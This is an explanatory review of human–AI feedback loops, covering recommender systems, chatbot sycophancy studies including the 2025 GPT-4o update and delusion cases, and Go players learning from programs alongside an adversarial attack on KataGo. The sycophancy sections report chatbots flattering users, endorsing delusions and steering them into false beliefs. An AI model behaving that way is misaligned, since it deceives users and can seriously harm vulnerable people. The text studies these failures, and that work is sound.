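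They also leave open which preferences should count. A man who has come to love opera through an app would not want its recommendations judged by his taste at sixteen. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), also by Carroll and colleagues, formalizes this problem by letting the value of an event depend on the preferences a person holds at the time. It then compares eight possible goals for an AI system in this situation, each of which either can permit undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical. If this analysis is right, a company can't solve the problem just by designing its recommender to give people what they want.

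Real platforms provide some evidence, though it can be hard to tell a new preference from one the algorithm has only just detected. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to sleep, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

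Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to learn whether they liked them, and that the occasional signal was too weak to change its policy. The campaign forced it to show more of these videos, people responded, and it learned to suggest related ones. In the sport example, a temporary boost like this would have no lasting effect, because retraining returns to 0.5 from any starting point. But a system that changes only after a strong enough signal can stay in its old state for a long time and, once it changes, stay in the new one.

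On this account, the campaign revealed a preference that people already had. Luo and colleagues support this account with changes in the mix of videos people saw and with differences between users who had previously seen many such videos and those who had seen few. This evidence helps show that the recommender adapted, but it is harder to rule out that a week of celebrity videos at 2 a.m. also created some of the interest, because users with a new taste and users with an old one would click similarly.

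In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched from it to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and moved towards more conservative positions on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm had shown them more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets.

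The experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may take much longer to change than an opinion about a current issue. This is plausible, but seven weeks is too short to distinguish a slow effect from no effect. The experiment also doesn't show that X changed people's opinions by predicting them accurately. Any feed with the same political slant might have had the same effect, even one that showed everyone the same posts.

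Other studies attribute more of the influence to users. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a YouTube study by Cho and co-workers, which found that recommendations can contribute to political polarisation, but mainly through users' existing preferences. An experiment by Huszár and co-workers found that Twitter's personalised timeline amplified messages from mainstream right-wing parties more than those from left-wing ones. The experiment measured what people saw, which doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind.

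Companies could settle more of these questions than outsiders can. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. The researchers wanted to measure how recommendations affect which titles people watch, so for five weeks they replaced some of each group's suggestions to give more exposure to one category, such as films or unscripted shows. Following the same groups afterwards would help show whether their tastes had changed too.

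Even a randomised test can mislead a company about a system that learns. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that companies usually try a new model on a small group while everyone else keeps the old one. The old model still determines which videos become popular and what creators have reason to make. The test therefore measures how the new model performs in an environment the old one shaped, and the result may differ once everyone has the new model.

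### What users can change

When an app keeps a separate forecast for each person, retraining can amplify a deliberate change in one user's choices. Suppose the user in the sport example decides to pick sport ten percentage points less often, whatever the app shows her. Her rule becomes p = 0.1 + 0.6s, and retraining now ends at 0.25 instead of 0.5. This drop is two and a half times the size of her initial change, because each match she skips also leads the app to suggest fewer matches.

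This can go wrong if the app anticipates its own influence. With her new rule, its error is 0.10 when it shows no sport and 0.30 when it shows only sport. It would therefore minimize its error by removing sport entirely, although she only wanted less of it.

She could instead resist the app's influence by picking sport less often when she sees a lot of it and more often when she sees little. With p = 0.8 − 0.6s, retraining still ends at 0.5 after overshooting a few times. But the error is now 0.80 at both extremes and 0.25 in the middle, so even a system that anticipates its influence would not reduce its error by pushing her to either extreme. The YouTube user who likes unwanted videos may be attempting something similar. Resisting takes effort and works only if she notices what the app is doing to her, so she has to predict the app to some extent.

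It also requires knowing what the app records. The researchers in the music experiment told participants this, but most platforms leave people to guess. A user gains little by carefully rating every song if the app learns mainly from listening time. Private browsing and separate accounts require less knowledge because they keep behavior out of a person's main record, however the algorithm would have interpreted it. The survey shows that some people use these methods, but not how much doing so improves their recommendations.

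Many apps also learn from all their users' combined behavior, so one person has almost no effect on them. If a thousand users shared the same sport forecast and one of them stopped picking sport, the forecast would fall from 50% to about 49.9%. If a hundred stopped, it would fall to 45% after the first retraining and eventually to about 39%. Part of that decline would come from the other nine hundred, who would pick less sport because the app would suggest it to them less. A coordinated minority can therefore change the system by more than its own choices would alone, and the change also affects people who never joined.

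The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. According to Treiman and colleagues' 2023 paper, users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and anti-Semitic, and the company had to shut it down within 16 hours. These users didn't need to know how Tay worked in detail, only that it would learn from what they wrote. But their control over it lasted only until Microsoft switched it off. People who want a platform to serve them better have a harder task than people who want to break it, because they need the company to keep running the system they have changed.

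Turning the algorithm off with a setting requires no coordination or guesswork. The X experiment tested such a setting by moving some people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. Seven weeks later, their political views and the accounts they followed had changed little. A large study with Meta during the 2020 American election had also found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

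Neither result means that the algorithm had no influence in the first place. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the earlier studies could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the researchers turned it off. Gauthier and colleagues found a way this could happen. People who switched to X's algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and users continue to follow such accounts after the algorithm is off. This may not explain the whole difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, because the two tests involved different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have been easier to influence, or may have seen fewer posts from such accounts. Still, because users keep following these accounts, turning the algorithm off does not fully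 undo its effect on their feeds. To do that, a user would have to go through the accounts she follows and work out which ones she would have followed without the algorithm.

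## Chatbots and users who reinforce each other's beliefs

A person who has stopped trusting an algorithm can look through the accounts it led her to follow, but a change in her own judgement is harder to find. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) produced small changes in people's judgement in a series of laboratory experiments with 1,401 participants. They trained an AI system on slightly biased human answers and found that it was more biased than the people who gave them. New participants then picked up a bias from the system.

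### A bias that grows on its way through an AI system

In the first experiment, 50 people looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled 65.3% of new arrays "more sad".

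Another 50 people, who had shown no overall bias beforehand, then judged each array, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. While working with the network, they chose "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% by the end. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

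For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. The table shows how often each group chose "more sad"; the correct share is 50%.

| Stage | With a network in the middle | With people in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| The network or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
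| Last group, before seeing those answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Last group, while seeing them | 56.3% | 51.5% |

When people took the network's place, the bias didn't grow significantly at any stage. The network amplified the bias because the first group's answers were inconsistent, which made exaggerating the bias a good way to predict them. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces contain no clue to the answer, always choosing the more common one is right 53% of the time, while choosing it at random 53% of the time is right only 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²).

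The network was also slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from, judging 66% of the arrays correctly compared with their 63%. It was reasonable to give its answers some weight, but its mistakes were mostly in the same direction.

Two more groups were misled about whose answers they were seeing. One saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but thought they came from an AI. Both groups became somewhat biased, reaching 55.3% and 54.6% by the end. The label had a larger effect on how often people changed an answer when the other party disagreed. They did so about 32% of the time if they thought the other party was an AI, whether or not it was. If they thought it was a person, they did so 17% of the time when it was actually the network and 11% when it was a person.

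The experiment covered only one cycle of the feedback loop, because the researchers did not train a second network on the last group's answers. That network might have been even more biased, or the bias might have levelled off.

The same kind of learning can help people when the AI is right. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving to the right, working in turn with three simple programs. With a program that was always correct, the average error of their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that guessed about 25 points too high, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two programs had influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more, and an influence is harder to correct when people don't notice it.

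These tasks are simple, but an experiment with a real product gave a similar result. The image generator Stable Diffusion drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After looking at such pictures, people became more likely to pick a white man when asked who in a set of photographs was most likely to be a financial manager, while people who had looked at abstract patterns did not.

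### Training an assistant to please

A chatbot can pick up a bias towards agreement from people's approval, much as the face network picked up its bias from errors in their answers. Developers who train an assistant on human feedback often use a *preference model*, which learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they will like. The developers use these predictions to score the assistant's answers during training. If people tend to like hearing that they are right, the preference model learns this, and the assistant learns to agree with them. *Sycophancy* is an AI assistant's tendency to say what it predicts the user wants to hear, even when that is false.

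On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the chatbot's new memory feature strengthened the effect. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests had found nothing wrong. Some experts had been uneasy about the model's style, but the company had no test for excessive agreement and went ahead with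 the update because the other results were good.

The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The oracle recommender had the same weakness. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, that users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, as "AI and society have co-evolved". OpenAI could respond to the unwanted outcome by restoring the old model for everyone, but users who had already acted on the flattery couldn't undo that as easily.

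Users of other assistants also reward answers that may not be good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

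Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and let the preference model choose among them. It chose answers that did so about as often as random selection would. The model was therefore less biased than the users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't correct the problem, and it sometimes passed over a better answer.

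### A user with the wrong model of the assistant

An assistant that agrees too often misleads people only if they don't account for this. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that the tax office has overcharged him. He tells an assistant about his suspicion in three separate conversations, and it agrees each time. He believes that it agrees with true claims 90% of the time and with false ones 30% of the time.

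Each agreement should then multiply the odds that he is right by 90/30, or 3. After three agreements, the odds have gone from 1 to 27, a probability of 27/28, or 96%. But the assistant actually agrees with false claims 80% of the time, so each agreement should multiply the odds by only 90/80, or 1.125. After three agreements, the odds should be 1.42, a probability of 59%.

If the man is wrong about his taxes, there is still a 51% chance (0.8³) that the assistant will agree with him three times in a row. He thinks the chance is under 3%. About half of the people who bring the assistant a false suspicion like his will end up 96% sure of it. He would need 28 agreements in a row to justify that much confidence, even if each answer were independent of the others. If the assistant makes the same mistake every time he asks, he learns even less by repeating the question.

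His reasoning is correct, so thinking harder about the three answers won't help. He needs a better estimate of how often the assistant agrees with false claims, which he could get by asking it about claims he knows are false. It would agree with about eight out of ten of them, rather than the three he expects.

In Loewith's terms, the user loses out because he predicts the assistant badly. The assistant in this example doesn't need to predict him, since it would agree just as often with anyone else.

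### Whether knowing about the flattery protects people

Users may know that assistants flatter them without knowing how much. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly to test whether a chatbot could still lead them into false beliefs.

In the simulation, a user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each side. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply it reports one of them at random, and in a sycophantic reply it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, making something up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic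 replies, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

In the model, this happened less than 0.8% of the time when the chatbot was always impartial. When the user assumed the chatbot was impartial but all its replies were sycophantic, this happened half the time. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

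Forbidding the chatbot to make things up lowered the rate but did not solve the problem. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user says they are dangerous. A random piece of evidence supports her 40% of the time, but the chatbot chooses between two pieces, and at least one supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). She thinks it picks at random, so she usually becomes more confident in her mistake, even though every report she hears is true.

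Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot chooses its replies, except for how often it is sycophantic. She began by treating every rate as equally likely and estimated the true one as she went along. This greatly reduced false beliefs at every setting. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, false beliefs were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the flattery became obvious and she discounted it. An informed user did worse against a sycophantic chatbot that could only report true evidence than against one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise.

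The remaining risk for an informed user is small, however. If she has a correct model of the chatbot and starts at even odds, a standard result in probability theory puts her chance of becoming 99% sure of something false at no more than 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. Most of the danger in the simulations therefore comes from users who have the wrong model of the chatbot, like the man with the tax bill. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small risk is serious when hundreds of millions of people use these systems.

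They regard this ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That is reasonable given how logically she thinks, but her situation differs from a real person's in ways that weaken the comparison. She hears evidence only from the chatbot and keeps talking to it for 100 rounds, while a real person can ask a doctor or end the chat. She also knows exactly how reliable each kind of evidence is, which real people seldom do.

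As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and co-workers, who found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of replies across several leading models in 2025. The informed user starts to recognize the flattery at about this rate. But the rate depends on how researchers provoke sycophancy, and companies have since replaced those models.

In studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some real users who noticed the chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, but others thought the agreement was justified or even welcome. One described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The simulation leaves out users who predict the chatbot correctly and go along with it anyway.

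### Belief amplification

The simulated chatbot uses the same strategy throughout a conversation. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that real chatbots change along with the user. A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

Dohnány and colleagues call their version of this process *bidirectional belief amplification*. It needs no retraining, because a chatbot rereads the whole conversation before each reply. For example, a woman might write that her colleagues may be excluding her. The chatbot tends to agree with users and adapt to their style, so it treats her suspicion as plausible. She gives the reply extra weight because it fits what she already thought, and takes it for an outside opinion even though it partly repeats her own. She sounds more certain in her next message,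 and the chatbot adapts to that too. She may also grow attached to the chatbot and see less of the people who would have disagreed with her.

The account requires only that the chatbot write as if it believed something, whether or not it does. Dohnány and colleagues expect the mechanism to affect many people mildly and a few severely. They think people with psychosis are at particular risk because such people tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

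Dohnány and colleagues also used simulated users in their own test. One copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose team had gone to lunch without him, and another copy played the chatbot. Over 300 short conversations, when one side's message was more paranoid, the other's reply tended to be more paranoid too. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia. Language models playing worried employees may also react differently from real ones. The researchers acknowledge that much of their account is speculative.

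Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same pattern in real conversations. Nineteen people who had developed delusions while using chatbots donated their chat logs, which contained 390,447 messages. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient, or that they had made it so. A language model labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

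Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each such message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades. The model predicted users' messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages as well as the user's own. Users strongly influenced the chatbot's next reply, but this influence faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but exceeded the users' influence on the chatbot after about two turns.

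The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on it. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, while each of the other influences raised the odds by a quarter to a half. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain this. Once the chatbot has written that a user's theory will change physics, it also tends to stay consistent with that claim. If this is right, starting a new conversation should remove much of the effect, unless a memory feature carries it over.

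A simpler explanation for part of the result is that a conversation about one subject, such as a perpetual motion machine, will contain many similar messages in a row whether or not each one causes the next. Mehta and colleagues warn that their method shows only that some messages help to predict others. Human raters also found that about a third of the user messages the language model marked as endorsing a delusion did not endorse one, and the raters often disagreed among themselves.

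### How often it happens

Journalists reported the best-known cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men suspected at some point that the chatbot was flattering them but carried on. Chandra and colleagues, relying on press reports, report almost 300 documented cases and link serious ones to at least 14 deaths. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many go unreported or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

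Sharma and colleagues' study gives a better idea of how often chatbots put users at risk of forming false beliefs. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, and found a severe risk in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would amount to 76,000 daily. Severe cases of users handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant were rarer, but each type appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

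The rates depend strongly on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. When a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, it was usually because Claude had agreed too readily, and seldom because it had invented something. In most of these conversations, the user built on each confirmation and the distortion grew, as Dohnány and colleagues' account would predict.

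Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm as well as risk. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, a user appeared to have done something that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since most people don't come back to tell a chatbot how things turned out.

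Users who regretted an action gave their conversations fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, while users who had adopted a false belief gave more. Those who felt regret could see that something had gone wrong and complain or stop. Users with false beliefs were satisfied, so neither they nor a company that relied on their ratings had any sign that something needed to change.

The figures are approximate. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since someone who rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The study also covers only one company's users and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track a belief that builds over several weeks.

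### Causes and vulnerable users

Among Claude users who left ratings, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic had released new models shortly before. But the rise continued over several months, and Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, more vulnerable people started using them, or users became more open. Better models may also have changed who leaves ratings. If fewer people leave ratings to complain about basic mistakes, troubling conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

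The same difficulty affects the case reports. People who are becoming psychotic may spend more time with a chatbot, just as earlier patients built delusions around radio and television, which supplied the content without necessarily causing the illness. Torres had no history of mental illness, but that doesn't rule this out, because nobody has a history before their first episode. Mehta and colleagues recruited most of their participants through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so their sample can't show how often similar conversations end harmlessly. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to be risky, but this would be true whether chatbots cause distress or distressed people seek out chatbots.

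An experiment could separate these explanations, but it would be unethical to give people a chatbot designed to make them delusional, so researchers have studied milder effects. Glickman and Sharot compared participants' judgements with their own earlier ones, so vulnerability can't explain why the participants became biased. A study by Cheng and co-workers, published in *Science* in 2026, comes closer to everyday use. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, the study found that sycophantic answers were common across leading models and could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI and their dependence on it.

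These results make it plausible that chatbots contribute to serious delusions, but a biased judgement about faces or a stubborn attitude in a quarrel is much less extreme than a belief that the universe is false. The GPT-4o update could help to show whether chatbots also contribute to more serious cases. It changed the assistant for reasons unrelated to any user's state of mind, so OpenAI could compare the same people's messages before, during and after it. The update's three days may be too short for the worst cases to develop, but the comparison could show whether users' beliefs begin to shift when the assistant agrees more.

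### Remedies

Most proposed remedies have been tested only in simulations. In Chandra and colleagues' model, restricting the chatbot to true statements and informing the user about sycophancy each reduced false beliefs but did not eliminate them. People who notice flattery react to it in mixed ways, which suggests that warnings would work less well in practice than on an ideal reasoner. Making chatbots more caring can backfire. In a study described by Dohnány and colleagues, training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistakes.

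Changing the reward is a more direct approach. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update did this crudely, but a test by Sharma and colleagues suggests that it can be done more precisely. They compared a preference model's choices among 32 answers to a prompt with those of an idealised selector that always avoided answers that took over the user's judgement. The preference model sometimes failed to choose a better answer that was available. However, they did not train an assistant with a changed reward or show that users would be better off.

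It is also unclear how a chatbot should respond to someone who already believes a delusion. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, and they measured only the effect of messages that endorsed delusions, not of refusals or corrections. They propose testing whether chatbots can recover when given real conversations that have already gone wrong. This test could be run without risk to anyone, but it would measure only the chatbot's replies, and a sensible reply might still not change the user's mind.

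## Go players and Go programs that learn from each other

Go players who change their minds after studying with a program are more likely than chatbot users to find out whether they were right, because each game has a winner. Professionals have studied with programs far stronger than any human since about 2017, and researchers can measure what they gained by comparing their play with earlier games, whose records go back centuries. People have also influenced the programs. They found a serious fault in one of the strongest, and its developer has retrained it on positions that show the fault.

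### From human games to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. No computer can search every possible game, so people and programs both have to judge which moves are worth considering and who is ahead.

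AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its developers had first trained it to imitate human games, then had it improve by playing against itself. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a kind of move that professionals considered bad. AlphaGo had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals were trying such moves within months.

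AlphaGo Zero, its successor, started with only the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses both to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the moves the search chose and its estimates better match the actual results. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, the version that had defeated the world's top player, Ke Jie.

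*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual rating formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Free programs that use the same method, such as Leela Zero and KataGo, have since become standard study tools.

### How much professionals improved

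In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they compared the winning chance after KataGo's preferred move with that after the professional's move. If these were 54% and 51%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

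They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 9 scored 51, and one where it came at move 15 scored 45.

The quality of professional moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty rose too. Before superhuman programs appeared, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Other moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so by this estimate novel moves ended up only 0.09 points worse.

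Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to about 18 percentage points of winning chance by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved. The professionals' results can't show this improvement, because they mostly play each other and if everyone improves equally they win as often as before, so the study needs KataGo as an outside judge. This favors players who have adopted a program's style, but KataGo is so much stronger than they are that its evaluations are usually a good guide.

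*Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues that dates the change more precisely. The quality of play stayed level until a free program appeared in early 2017, rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. Players apparently needed a program to practise with, and seeing AlphaGo win in 2016 was not enough. The review also describes Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the result fits the timing of the wider improvement.

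### Copying moves or learning principles

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising the programs' moves could alone explain the players' improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the database by move 21. Players' replies improved even when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if they predated 2016, the rise in novelty barely changed.

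These tests make it unlikely that players only recited whole openings. They are weaker evidence against players reciting smaller patterns, because a new board position can contain a familiar corner. Beheim cites two games, from 1916 and 2017, in which the same five-move sequence begins at move 8 in one and move 10 in the other. A professional who has learned a corner sequence from a program can use it at move 30 of a game nobody has played before. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be its close second choice, or another program's first choice.

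In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured *strategic tension*, or how much the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. Their method treats groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. It adds a stone at random, checks how KataGo's forecast of who will own each area changes, and links groups and areas whose forecasts change together. The tension is a single number for the whole network, its largest eigenvalue. It falls when a player secures a weak group and rises when she leaves several fights open at once.

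In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its old level. Recent games are closer to those of strong programs. General improvement doesn't explain the rise in tension, because among amateurs tension falls as players get better. A willingness to leave fights open is closer to a principle than to a move, so players can't learn it by memorizing a sequence.

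However, the rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were still no match for top professionals, so learning from stronger programs can't account for all of it. Cerioli and colleagues also report that professionals have not adopted habits found in a mixed group of tournament programs, such as playing further from the previous move. This is only weak evidence against copying, because Leela Zero hardly differs from people in these habits. Professionals now enter more complex positions, but they seem to have learned to want such positions faster than they have learned to handle them, since they make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

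### Whether styles have become more alike

If everyone studies with the same few programs, players could become both better and more alike. Beheim looked at this in 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, classifying openings by their first two moves. He measured diversity as the effective number of openings, which is 11 if players use 11 openings equally often.

The diversity of openings reached its low points in 1996 and 2012, before any superhuman program existed, and rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared. Beheim links the earlier decline in diversity to players merging from many small communities into a few large ones, which online play made easier. On this evidence, the programs did not make openings uniform. However, the evidence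 covers only two moves, a small part of a game, and one popular family of openings did lose many of its continuations after 2016.

Chess players report a stronger effect. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of the chess experts agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. These are opinions about chess, not Go, but players might well notice a loss of style that doesn't show up in a count of first moves.

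People and Go programs have found some of the same moves independently. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a test in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games. Its choices matched the players' moves more and more often over the centuries, with a steep increase after 2017. The long rise suggests that people were slowly finding good moves on their own, and the steep increase suggests that they then copied some from programs. Beheim points out that programs with no human training data arrived at the main human openings. Ke Jie was therefore too harsh, at least about openings, when he said after his defeat that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

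### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead. An early version won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon, which worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another attacker.

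The new attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this only one move before the capture, when it can no longer save the stones.

KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches, measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97% of games against it. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72%. Human amateurs can beat the attacker because it otherwise plays badly.

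Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several programs.

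The attacker therefore had a predictive advantage, as expected of the winner under Loewith's hypothesis, but it was extremely narrow. Nobody can predict most of KataGo's moves without being about as strong as KataGo, but Pelrine only needed to know how it would respond to a ring and how to create one.

### Why a much stronger program can have a predictable fault

A Go program's average strength depends on how often each kind of position comes up. Suppose a program has a fault that appears by chance in one game in 100,000 and always makes it lose. The fault lowers the program's overall win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. But an opponent who can produce the position in nine games out of ten will win those nine, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

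Self-play can leave such a fault in place because both players are copies of the same program. They seldom build large rings, and when one does form, they misjudge it in the same way. Neither copy attacks it, so the error doesn't show in the game's result and training doesn't correct it. In theory, idealised self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent could exploit the program, but real training evidently does not.

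This explanation is plausible but not proven. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the cause might instead be the type of network that most Go programs use. These networks combine information from small neighborhoods of the board, and might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant points directly. The program had the same weakness, which makes self-play the more likely cause, though another design might still avoid the fault.

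### Attempts to repair it

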